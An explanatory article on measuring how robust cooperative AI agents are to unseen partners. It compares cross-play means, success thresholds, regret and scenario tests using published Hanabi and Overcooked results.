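# Measuring whether a cooperative agent is robust to unseen partners: averages, thresholds and scenarios

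## Unseen partners and three ways to score an agent with them

A cooperative agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that works with others towards a shared goal. Developers usually train such agents in fixed teams, where the same programs practise together until the team does well. Afterwards the agent may have to work with people, or with programs from other developers. A partner that it never met in training is an unseen partner, and an agent that keeps doing well with such partners is robust to them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which are developed separately but have to make way for one another on the road. Researchers measure this robustness in several ways, which can rank the same two agents differently.

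### Rewards, policies and conventions

Suppose two workers spend an hour carrying boxes in opposite directions along a narrow corridor. The pair gets one point, called a shared reward, for each box that either worker delivers. The hour is an episode, and the pair's total for the hour is the return. Each worker also follows a policy, which is a rule, perhaps never put into words, for choosing what to do next given what has happened so far.

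Whenever the two meet, they have to step aside. They pass if both step to their own right or both to their own left, but if one goes right and the other left, they bump into each other and lose time. "Keep right" is a convention: an arbitrary way of acting or signalling that works only if the partner follows it too. Two people who have shared the corridor for months have settled on a side, and their hourly totals would not show that they depend on it. This becomes a problem when one of them works with a stranger, who may step to the other side. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with robots. Whether a team learns to swerve left or right is random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

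Signals work in the same way. In a small game that Hayler and colleagues use, one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a lamp for a partner, who has to guess the animal. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes. Either earns 10 points if both players use it, but a wrong guess loses 10. In one failed game, the language model Gemini 3 Pro chose "on means cat" and GPT-5.2 read the lamp as "on means dog", each having reasoned that its own choice was the usual one. The first player could instead have removed a wall to let the partner see the animal, for a guaranteed 5 points.

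### Self-play and cross-play

Write J(p, q) for the expected return, meaning the average over very many episodes, when policy p takes the first position in the team and policy q the second. (Many papers also multiply later rewards by a factor a little below one, so that they count for less.) A training run for a two-player task produces a pair of policies, a₁ and a₂, one for each position. Its self-play score is J(a₁, a₂), the return of a policy with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with. Cross-play pairs agents from separate runs. The two positions may involve different work, so Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over both ways of seating runs a and b:

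XP(a, b) = ½ [ J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂) ]

With S training runs, an evaluator can record the mean return of every pairing in an S × S table, the cross-play matrix. The S diagonal cells hold the self-play scores, and the S(S − 1) off-diagonal cells hold the cross-play scores. Wolski and colleagues average each group and take the difference. A large gap suggests that the agents rely on conventions from their own training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that the gap can also arise when a new partner's slightly different timing leads an agent into situations it never saw in training.

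An early matrix of this kind appears in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In one simple game, its diagonal averaged 30.44 and its other cells 20.03, a loss of 34.2%, although the runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events of training. Pairing agents from runs that differ only in seed is called inter-seed cross-play. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) says it is still the main measure in the field and calls a high score on it necessary but not sufficient. An agent that fails with partners trained the same way is unlikely to do well with other unseen partners, but partners trained the same way are about the easiest it could face.

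*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which separately developed agents meet without further training or prior agreement on how to play. Their designers may have agreed on a common learning method, and each agent can assume that the other was built for such meetings. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reviews the wider problem of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins teammates whose behaviour its designer did not control. These teammates may be of any competent kind, including those with some private aims.

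### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most of the experiments use one of two games. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who score as a team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours; each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players try to build a stack in each colour, from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards, or four in larger groups, and sees the other players' cards but not their own.

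On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. This uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or finishing a stack. If a player plays a card that does not fit its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. At the end, the team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but it scores 0 if it has lost all three lives.

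*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to fully identify every card it needs. Players therefore also infer meaning from their partner's choice of hint. If a partner points out a single red card early in the game, a player can guess that it is a playable 1, because the partner would have little reason to mention it otherwise. Programs that train together find codes much harder to guess. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mark the partner's newest card as playable.

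Carroll and colleagues also built the standard version of Overcooked, which simplifies the video game of the same name. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and take it to the serving area. Each delivered soup earns the team 20 points, the only points available. At every step, a cook moves in one of four directions, does nothing, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. Carroll and colleagues add up the points over 400 steps, so a return of 160 means the team delivered eight soups.

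Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty comes from dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way, not from hidden information. How much each of these matters depends on the layout. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks collide easily, and in Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better if they pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it, though this strategy isn't obvious.

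### A distribution that nobody knows

Suppose that an agent with policy π will meet partner q with probability P(q). Its expected return in use is then a weighted sum over every partner it might meet:

V(π) = Σ P(q) · J(π, q)

Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, define ad hoc teamwork as the search for a policy that maximizes this quantity, and they treat both the set of partners and the probabilities as unknown. More data would not fully solve this problem. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, observe that deploying an agent changes what it encounters, because people adjust to it. The true P therefore does not exist before release, so no one can sample it. Evaluators can instead assemble a partner pool, a set of partners that stands in for the future ones, and calculate something from the agent's results with that pool.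 How well the pool represents future partners depends on how the evaluators chose it.

Two further definitions help to separate a poor agent from a poor partner. The best response to q is the policy that earns the highest possible return with q. The agent's regret with q is that highest return minus the return the agent actually gets:

regret(π, q) = J(best response to q, q) − J(π, q)

An agent that scores 10 with a partner has a regret of 2 if the best possible score with that partner is 12, and a regret of 90 if the best possible score is 100.

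### Two agents with the same average

Take a pool of five partners and two agents, A and B, with these returns:

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Partner 4 | Partner 5 | Mean | Minimum | Share of partners reaching 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Agent B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60% |

If the game is Overcooked, A delivers three soups with every partner, while B delivers five with each of three partners and none with the other two.

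The agents have the same average score. Treating them as equal is right if future partners resemble those in the pool, in the same proportions, and only total output matters. But the tie depends on those proportions. If a share f of future partners behave like partners 4 and 5, B's expected score is 100 × (1 − f), which is 90 when f is 10%, well ahead of A, and 30 when f is 70%. In the pool, f is 40% only because its maker included two such partners.

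A threshold metric counts how often the result is good enough. With a threshold of 40, A's success rate is 100% and B's is 60%. B's 40% failure rate comes from two pairings that scored zero, meaning they achieved none of the task. The average hid these total failures. The threshold has to be defensible, because the choice can reverse the ranking. Raising it from 40 to 80 drops A's success rate to 0% and leaves B's at 60%. In some tasks, the threshold comes from the application. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, mention surgery, where falling below a certain level is unacceptable whatever the average, and for such cases they recommend looking at the minimum.

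Neither figure explains why B fails. Regret does show that B could have done better with partners 4 and 5. A earned 60 with each of them, so the best response to each earns at least 60, and B's regret there is at least 60. To find the cause, an evaluator has to look at what these two partners do. Perhaps both stop moving for long stretches and B stands waiting for them. The evaluator can turn that into a scenario test, which fixes the situation, the partner's behaviour or both. For example, a soup is ready, the partner does nothing, and the agent passes if it delivers the soup itself. Knott and colleagues wrote tests of this sort for Overcooked. A scenario can cover behaviour too rare to turn up in a pool of five partners, but the result doesn't measure how often a future partner will behave that way.

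### Partners, measurements and combination

Reporting a robustness score requires deciding who the partners are, what to measure in each pairing, and how to combine the measurements. Papers do not always keep these three decisions separate.

The choice of partners can decide which agent is best. Hu and colleagues illustrate zero-shot coordination with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, and each team does so independently of the others. With a pool of such agents as partners, as Treutlein and colleagues note, the best strategy is to pick among the nine at random, for an expected return of about 0.11, while the 0.9 lever earns nothing. Agents built for zero-shot coordination pull the 0.9 lever because it is the only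 one that both players can single out. With these partners, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 every time and the other nine earn nothing.

Actual pools vary about as much. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes partners trained by the same method from those trained by different methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) includes both kinds, along with programs that stand in for human players and a study with 40 human participants.

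Evaluations also differ in what they measure. Return is the usual measure, but the *State Blocking* paper also counts blocked moves per delivered soup and has participants rate the collaboration on a seven-point scale. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports success rates and scores for how realistic the driving is in its cross-play matrices. Scoring rules can differ even within the same game. A Hanabi team that loses its last life with 18 cards on the stacks gets 0 under the published rules, but Bard and colleagues note that much previous research would have given it 18, a rule that makes teams that gamble look far better.

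Evaluators then combine the results, first over the episodes that an agent plays with each partner and then over the partners. Villin and colleagues compare the mean return, the lowest return and the highest regret for the same collection of teams. If a score uses a threshold, it matters whether the threshold is applied before or after the episodes are combined. Suppose an agent scores 100 in half its episodes with a certain partner and 0 in the other half. Its mean with that partner is 50, so the partner counts as a success if the threshold is 40. If the same threshold is applied to single episodes, the failure rate is 50%.

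## Average cross-play in Hanabi

Most early research on Hanabi measured self-play. When Bard and colleagues proposed the game as a benchmark in 2019, they added a second challenge, in which an agent joins a team it has never played with. Their test is more demanding than the one that later became standard.

### The Hanabi Challenge protocol

The evaluator assembles a held-out pool of agents with varied strategies, which may include hand-written programs and agents trained through self-play. Before each trial, the tested agent sees ten games that a team from the pool played on its own. It then takes a random seat in that team for one game, after which the evaluator wipes its memory. The evaluator runs at least 1,000 trials per team, using at least 100 different sets of example games, and reports the mean and standard deviation.

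In games with three or more players, copies of one pool agent fill all the other seats, because two different pool agents might fail to cooperate with each other through no fault of the tested agent. Bard and colleagues also ask for each pool team's score on its own and a table of the pool teams' scores with one another, which shows how much their strategies differ.

The ten example games make this a test of adaptation, because an agent could use them to work out what a red hint means to its new partners. The learning agents of 2019 had no way to use them, so Bard and colleagues paired eleven agents without example games, for 1,000 games per pairing. Ten of the agents came from separate runs of one learning method, ACHA, and one came from another, Rainbow. In the two-player game, every agent scored 20 or more with itself, but some scored almost nothing with any other agent. Hand-written programs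 were hard to include. One, SmartBot, crashed when its partner made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible.

Bard and colleagues expected standard pools of partners to become available to everyone. Most later papers instead dropped the example games and paired agents from separate training runs of a single method.

### Training with relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues did most to establish this practice with their paper introducing Other-Play, a training method for zero-shot coordination. Other-Play relies on symmetries, which are relabellings that leave a game unchanged. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so a code built on red hints would work equally well with blue ones.

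Self-play training looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the highest average over all the relabellings φ in the set of symmetries Φ:

J_OP(π) = average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed. In practice, the training program shuffles the colours separately for each player in every game, so one player's red may be the other's green. A code that depends on red then usually fails, so the agents have to learn signals that work however the colours are shuffled.

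In the lever game, this objective favours the 0.9 lever because a relabelling can swap the nine 1-point levers with each other, but not with the only lever that has a different payoff.

Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on labels. One agent in the experiment used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works equally well when the colours are swapped.

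### The matrix and its mean

Hu and colleagues started from SAD, at the time the strongest self-play learning method for Hanabi. They trained it with and without Other-Play (OP), and with and without an extra task (AUX) in which the network predicts whether a card is playable or discardable. They trained 12 agents for each of the four combinations, using three seeds for each of four network designs. Every pairing of agents from the same combination played 10,000 games.

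For a matrix of S agents, Wolski and colleagues write the two averages and the gap as follows:

mean SP = (1/S) · Σ XP(i, i)

mean XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σ XP(i, j), over all i ≠ j

gap = mean SP − mean XP

With 12 agents, the first average covers 12 cells and the second covers 132. The table gives Hu and colleagues' results, with the gap and the last column calculated from them.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Cross-play without the worst agent | Worst agent's mean with the others |
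|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 | 3.02 | 0.0 |
| SAD + OP | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 | 18.28 | 0.5 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 | 21.09 | 0.5 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 | 22.49 | 20.0 |

Judged by self-play, the four methods are practically equal. Their cross-play means differ by almost 20 points.

A small gap is good only if the scores are high, since agents that never score a point also have a gap of zero. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) could close the gap in Yokai, a newer benchmark game, only with a training setting so extreme that the agents hardly learned to play.

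### How one incompatible agent moves the mean

Hu and colleagues recalculated each cross-play mean after removing the worst agent, and this second figure makes it possible to work out how that agent did. Each agent appears in 22 of the 132 cells, or one sixth of them. The full mean is therefore one sixth of the worst agent's mean plus five sixths of the mean without it, which gives:

worst agent's mean = 6 × (cross-play) − 5 × (cross-play without the worst agent)

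For SAD + AUX, one of the twelve agents failed almost totally with the other eleven, averaging about 0.5 points (6 × 17.65 − 5 × 21.09) and lowering the overall mean by 3.4 points. That agent must have scored well in self-play, because the self-play mean of 24.09 has a margin of only 0.03, which would be larger if any of the twelve had scored poorly.

A mean of 17.65 could also come from twelve agents that all do moderately well together. The difference matters because an incompatible agent can be found and replaced, while a moderate loss with every partner calls for a different training method. Plain SAD is a third case, in which nearly all agents fail with one another, so removing the worst one raises the mean only from 2.52 to 3.02.

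The outlier also affects the comparison between methods. Adding Other-Play to SAD + AUX improves the full mean by 4.42 points, but by only 1.40 when each method's worst agent is excluded. About two thirds of the apparent benefit comes from avoiding one bad run. That may be a real benefit, since a developer who trains a single agent could get a bad run, so the trimmed mean can't replace the full one. But one bad run in twelve is weak evidence of how often such runs occur.

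The usual error margins understate this uncertainty. Forkel and colleagues show that the off-diagonal mean is unbiased but its standard error is not, because the calculation treats cells that share an agent as independent. Hu and colleagues report 17.65 ± 0.69 for SAD + AUX. If none of the twelve runs had produced an incompatible agent, the mean would have been about 21.1, and if two had, about 14.5. Wolski and colleagues saw a similar effect in Yokai, where three of one implementation's eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest. Those three agents take part in 36 of the 56 off-diagonal cells.

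Forkel and colleagues recommend using each agent in only one pairing, so 12 agents would give six independent pairs for a two-player game. This wastes a lot of training. They kept the usual method for their own main Hanabi results, partly because a single two-player run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor.

### Scoring a game with no lives left

A Hanabi mean also depends on the scoring rule for games in which a team loses all its lives. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, call the published rule (zero) "strict" and the alternative (the points so far) "lenient". The two means are related in a simple way:

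lenient mean = strict mean + (share of games lost) × (average points in the lost games)

Bard and colleagues found that the choice matters considerably with unfamiliar teammates, though they note that it may matter little in self-play, where partners do not misread each other.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, scored the same games under both strict and lenient rules. Their data include 2,040 games played by a person with a program and 4,900 played by rule-based programs together. Under strict scoring, the human-AI teams averaged 7.2 and the AI-AI teams 10.7. Under lenient scoring, the averages were 12.1 and 11.7. The human-AI teams lost all their lives in 57.4% of games, with an average of 8.4 points on the stacks in those games, so the lenient rule raised their overall average by almost 5 points. The AI-AI teams gained only one point. Lenient scoring removes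 the AI-AI teams' clear lead but doesn't establish a lead for the human-AI teams, because the 0.4-point difference is within the margin of error.

Strict scoring is standard in reinforcement-learning benchmarks, according to Fukushima and colleagues, while many studies with human players and some tests of language models use the lenient rule. Hu and colleagues used the lenient rule when they had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and they lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of those games, respectively.

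Under the strict rule, only three of the self-play agent's 20 games would have counted, so its mean could not have exceeded 3.75. The Other-Play agent's mean would have been at most 13.75 and at least 4.95, because its nine lost games can account for at most 216 of its 315 points. The ranking is therefore the same under either rule, but a reader who sees only the mean of 9.15 might not guess that the self-play agent's teams lost 17 of their 20 games.

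### Failure, success and synergy

Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*, proposed labelling each pairing instead of only averaging. Write SP(a) and SP(b) for the two agents' self-play scores and XP(a, b) for their score together. The labels are:

- failure: XP(a, b) < min(SP(a), SP(b))
- success: min(SP(a), SP(b)) ≤ XP(a, b) ≤ max(SP(a), SP(b))
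- synergy: XP(a, b) > max(SP(a), SP(b))

If two agents score 20.1 and 20.8 in self-play, a joint score of 17.3 is a failure, 20.5 is a success and 23.2 is a synergy.

Jeon and Kim applied the labels to 11 separately trained Rainbow agents and six rule-based programs, and found no synergies. All 55 pairs of Rainbow agents were failures, and so were the 33 mixed pairs they list, although 11 agents and six programs would make 66. They counted all 15 pairs of rule-based programs as successes.

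These labels do not match what most people would call failure and success. The Rainbow agents scored almost 20 in self-play and mostly above 10 with one another, except for agent 7, which scored 19.58 with itself but did badly with all the others. Agent 7's pairings count as failures, but so do the much better ones. A pair of weak programs, Flawed and Internal, counts as a success with a score of 8.15 because Flawed scores only 7.59 with itself and Internal 9.97.

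The problem is worse in the results of Canaan and colleagues, who tested the same programs. Flawed, which gives random hints and plays cards that have as little as a 25% chance of fitting, scored 0.00 in self-play. With IGGI, a cautious program that scores 15.87 with itself, it got 0.15. This is a total failure by any ordinary standard, but the formula makes it a success. Indeed, an agent with a self-play score of zero can never be part of a failure, because no team can score less than zero. (It is unclear why Flawed does so much better in Jeon and Kim's experiment. The two papers' self-play scores for the other five programs agree to within a quarter of a point.)

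Tiny score differences can also change a pair's label. In Jeon and Kim's experiment, IGGI scored 15.88 with a program called VDB and 15.93 in self-play. By the formula this pair is a failure, although the paper counts it among the 15 successes. Canaan and colleagues trained five Rainbow agents whose ten pairings all scored between 18.30 and 19.33, yet six of these pairings would be labelled synergies, two successes and two failures.

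The labels measure whether a pair scores worse than its members do in self-play. This is useful, but an evaluator would also need a minimum acceptable score. To explain the losses, Jeon and Kim took about 86,000 game states and counted how often two Rainbow agents would choose different moves in the same state. The correlation between this count and the joint score was −0.978, and agent 7 stood out clearly. For the mixed pairs, whose scores were all low, the correlation was weaker, at −0.554.

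### The case for the average

Despite these weaknesses, the mean is still the usual summary. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation for a matrix of 20 agents in a smaller version of Hanabi.

One reason is that measuring cross-play takes little computation once the agents are trained. Training takes days, but Forkel and colleagues can play 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second. Anyone who has trained several agents to report a self-play score can therefore fill in the cross-play matrix with little extra computation. Hu and colleagues call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for a method's potential with human partners.

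The mean also fits the stated goal. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) names cross-play as the objective for evaluating agents in zero-shot coordination, and the off-diagonal mean estimates it. This mean is the weighted sum V(π) from the previous section, averaged over training runs, with other runs of the same method as the future partners. The designers' goal is therefore to raise this mean, not a score based on the minimum or on a threshold.

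Finally, a single number on a fixed scale lets researchers compare papers written years apart, if they use the same scoring rule and number of players. In two-player Hanabi, the best inter-seed mean rose to 24.30 in 2022 and then to 24.45 in the work of Forkel and colleagues. They used a standard learning method and changed one setting, increasing the reward for keeping the choice of moves varied during training, which discourages agents from committing to an arbitrary code. After training, the agents always take their most probable move. With the smaller reward, they scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play; with the larger one, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. A researcher looking only at self-play would have picked the smaller reward, which produced agents that scored nine points lower with unseen partners.

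The mean can barely separate good methods in the two-player game, because it has reached 24.45 out of 25, with a gap of 0.03. A high mean with similar partners also doesn't guarantee much about play with different ones. The self-play agent that averaged 20.99 with agents differing from it only in their seed lost 17 of its 20 games with people.

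## Counting delivered soups in Overcooked

Every soup delivered in Overcooked earns 20 points, so a team with a mean return below 20 averaged less than one delivery. This makes total failures easy to recognise and gives evaluators a natural threshold, the number of soups a team must deliver.

### Pairings that deliver nothing

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play on each of the five standard layouts, changing only the seed, and ran every pairing for 500 episodes. They then trained ten more per layout with state augmentation, which is explained below. The table gives mean returns with standard deviations, and also gives the cross-play means as numbers of soups.

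| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play in soups | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Augmented cross-play in soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 ± 1 | 257 ± 2 | 12.9 | 259 | 255 ± 6 | 12.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 ± 1 | 278 ± 1 | 13.9 | 277 ± 1 | 276 ± 1 | 13.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 ± 8 | 96 ± 72 | 4.8 | 269 ± 44 | 198 ± 50 | 9.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 ± 1 | 138 ± 70 | 6.9 | 200 ± 2 | 193 ± 21 | 9.7 |
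| Counter Circuit | 163 ± 14 | 59 ± 57 | 3.0 | 184 ± 15 | 140 ± 38 | 7.0 |

In Forced Coordination, all ten ordinary agents deliver about ten soups in self-play. Some cross-play pairings do just as well, while others average less than one soup. The mean of 6.9 soups (138 points) does not show this variation. If 31% of the pairings delivered nothing and the rest delivered ten soups each, the mean would be the same, but the standard deviation would be about 92 points. The reported figure is 70, so some pairings must lose only part of their output, assuming the standard deviation is taken over pairings.

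The Coordination Ring agents deliver ten or eleven soups in self-play. In cross-play, some pairings again do as well, but many deliver only a few. Counter Circuit has the worst results of the five layouts. Its agents deliver about eight soups in self-play, and a few pairings match that in cross-play, but most do poorly and some deliver nothing. The standard deviation on this layout is almost as large as the mean.

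Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages show negligible loss. Gessler and colleagues attribute this to the small number of high-scoring strategies in these layouts. Agents can still fail there with some partners. When the researchers tried the agents in the public Overcooked demonstration, a person could stop them in Cramped Room just by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, although they had learned every step needed to make another soup.

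### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions

Gessler and colleagues built a small game in which partners can fail only because of unfamiliar states, not incompatible conventions. As in the lamp game described earlier, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Here Alice presses one of N buttons, and the button and the animal together determine which of 2N bulbs lights up. If she presses button a, Bob sees bulb 2a light up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog.

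Bob doesn't need an agreement with Alice, because an even number always means a cat. Yet ten pairs trained by self-play did well only when each agent played with its own training partner, and failed when partners were swapped between pairs. A Bob whose Alice always pressed button 3 had seen only bulbs 6 and 7, so he had not learned how to respond to bulb 12. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

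State augmentation applies the same remedy to Overcooked:

1. All pairings of the ten policies play some episodes, and the training program saves every tenth state in a shared store.
2. Each policy then trains by self-play as usual, but every episode starts from a state drawn at random from the store.
3. The program repeats both steps ten times, with the same total amount of training as before.

Two different policies never train together, so they cannot develop a shared convention through practice. But they do get used to the states in which other policies leave the kitchen.

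The augmented agents had no total failures on any layout. In Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8. Gessler and colleagues infer from this that the old gap came largely from unfamiliar states, and that the original Overcooked is a poor benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

The inference is convincing for Forced Coordination and weaker for the other two layouts. The gap fell from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring, so a good part of it remained. Some of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring arose because a few augmented agents found faster strategies that scored about 300 points with a copy of themselves, so they had more to lose with a slower partner. Another possible flaw is that all ten policies practised from the same store of states, which may have made their habits more similar as well as making them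 more adaptable. The store also came from the same policies that were later paired in the test, so the experiment explains why these agents failed with each other but doesn't establish how they would do with partners from outside that group.

### Recipes that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues designed the kitchens in their new benchmark, OvercookedV2, so that familiarity with more states would not be enough. Each cook sees only two cells in any direction and starts in a random place. There are two possible recipes, each made from three units of a single ingredient, and only one cook can reach the sign that shows which to make. The recipe is redrawn after each delivery. A correct dish still earns 20 points, but a wrong one now loses 20. Without the penalty, the uninformed cook could ignore its partner and deliver the two dishes in turn.

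There are three kinds of layout, each with a simple and a harder version. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, for a small penalty. Agents trained together avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button. The team only finds out whether each delivery was correct, so two strangers have to work out a code as they go. Demo Cook has neither the button nor the feedback, but the informed cook can put the first ingredient into the pot so that its partner can infer the recipe.

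Gessler and colleagues tested ordinary self-play, state augmentation, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). Their version of Other-Play swaps the two ingredients at random. FCP trains an agent as the best response to a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. Each cell below gives the self-play figure first and the cross-play figure second, for ten seeds.

| Layout | Self-play training | State-augmented | Other-Play | FCP |
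|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, Simple | 154 ± 10; −55 ± 124 | 156 ± 29; −17 ± 115 | 122 ± 24; 4 ± 73 | 64 ± 58; 46 ± 47 |
| Grounded, Ring | 164 ± 10; −12 ± 75 | 165 ± 7; −16 ± 65 | 121 ± 36; −9 ± 21 | 86 ± 34; 6 ± 46 |
| Test-Time, Simple | 145 ± 22; −81 ± 99 | 161 ± 18; −55 ± 103 | 121 ± 37; −3 ± 51 | 35 ± 44; 6 ± 29 |
| Test-Time, Wide | 194 ± 12; −30 ± 96 | 137 ± 82; −12 ± 72 | 175 ± 54; −11 ± 42 | 95 ± 56; 23 ± 40 |
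| Demo Cook, Simple | 172 ± 19; 36 ± 82 | 170 ± 16; 112 ± 50 | 149 ± 25; 47 ± 48 | 22 ± 48; 1 ± 25 |
| Demo Cook, Wide | 195 ± 4; 40 ± 61 | 192 ± 7; 60 ± 60 | 162 ± 23; 62 ± 53 | 45 ± 43; 13 ± 28 |

State augmentation helps a good deal in the simple Demo Cook kitchen and much less elsewhere, which supports the claim that these layouts test more than familiarity. No method in the table comes close to closing the gap while also scoring well. (Coding agents have since beaten all of these cross-play scores, as Chirra and colleagues reported in November 2026.)

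With the penalty, the return divided by 20 is the number of correct dishes minus the number of wrong ones, ignoring points lost for pressing the button. The mean in the simple Test-Time kitchen is −81, so the average team delivered about four more wrong dishes than correct ones. With two recipes, a cook that reverses the meaning of its partner's code can deliver the wrong dish every time and score lower than if it had done nothing.

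A score of zero is now also ambiguous, because it could come from a team that stood still or from one that delivered five right dishes and five wrong ones. Gessler and colleagues watched recordings of the episodes and saw some teams stall completely and others deliver the wrong recipe repeatedly. When Other-Play raises the mean in the simple Test-Time kitchen from −81 to −3, the agents may have become better at coordinating, or just less likely to deliver anything. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs separate counts of correct and wrong dishes.

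### Choosing how many soups count as success

Suppose an evaluator decides that an episode succeeds if the team delivers at least k correct soups. The success rate is then:

SR(k) = (episodes with at least k correct deliveries) / (all episodes)

The formula works equally well with each partner's average in place of single episodes. Here is an invented example with three agents, five partners and one episode per pairing. Each cell is the number of soups delivered, and the last row shows the most that any agent could deliver with each partner.

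| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Partner 4 | Partner 5 | Mean | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Agent B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Agent C | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Best response | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | | |

The success rates under five different rules are:

| An episode succeeds if the team delivers at least | A | B | C |
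|---|---|---|---|
| 1 soup | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 4 soups | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 6 soups | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| half the agent's self-play score | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| half the best response's score | 60% | 80% | 60% |

At k = 1 the order is A, B, C, and at k = 6 it is C, B, A. In between, B ranks first, although it never has the highest mean.

A fixed k is the easiest rule to explain, and it suits a kitchen that needs a certain number of meals, but it doesn't carry over well from one layout to another. Eight soups would be a modest target in Asymmetric Advantages, where Gessler and colleagues' ordinary agents average almost 14 with any partner, but their Counter Circuit agents barely reach it in self-play. The threshold also has to be lower for shorter episodes, and it should not fall on a value where many results cluster. The Forced Coordination agents average 199 points in self-play, or 9.95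 soups, so applying a threshold of ten to that mean would make a practically perfect result count as a failure.

A threshold relative to self-play adjusts to the layout, but weak agents can meet it easily. Agent A passes with all five partners because it needs only two soups, while C needs five. An agent that delivers nothing in self-play would always pass, and Jeon and Kim's labels for Hanabi pairings have the same weakness. The threshold can also penalise an agent for improving in self-play. State augmentation raised the self-play mean in Coordination Ring from 214 to 269, so a threshold of half that mean would rise from 107 to about 135, and a pairing that still scored 120 would go from success to failure.

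Measuring against the best response also accounts for the partner. Agent A's four soups with partner 5 are the most any agent could achieve, while its three with partner 1 are less than a third of what was possible. This seems the fairest of the three rules for comparing agents, and the ZSC-Eval toolkit divides returns by the best response's return for a similar reason. However, the rule requires training a best response for every partner, and if that training stops short of the optimum, the threshold will be too low. The rule also doesn't measure whether the output is useful, since one soup counts as a success with a partner where the best possible result is two.

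The remaining option is to report SR(k) for every k. This curve contains the mean as well, because for whole soups

mean deliveries = SR(1) + SR(2) + SR(3) + …

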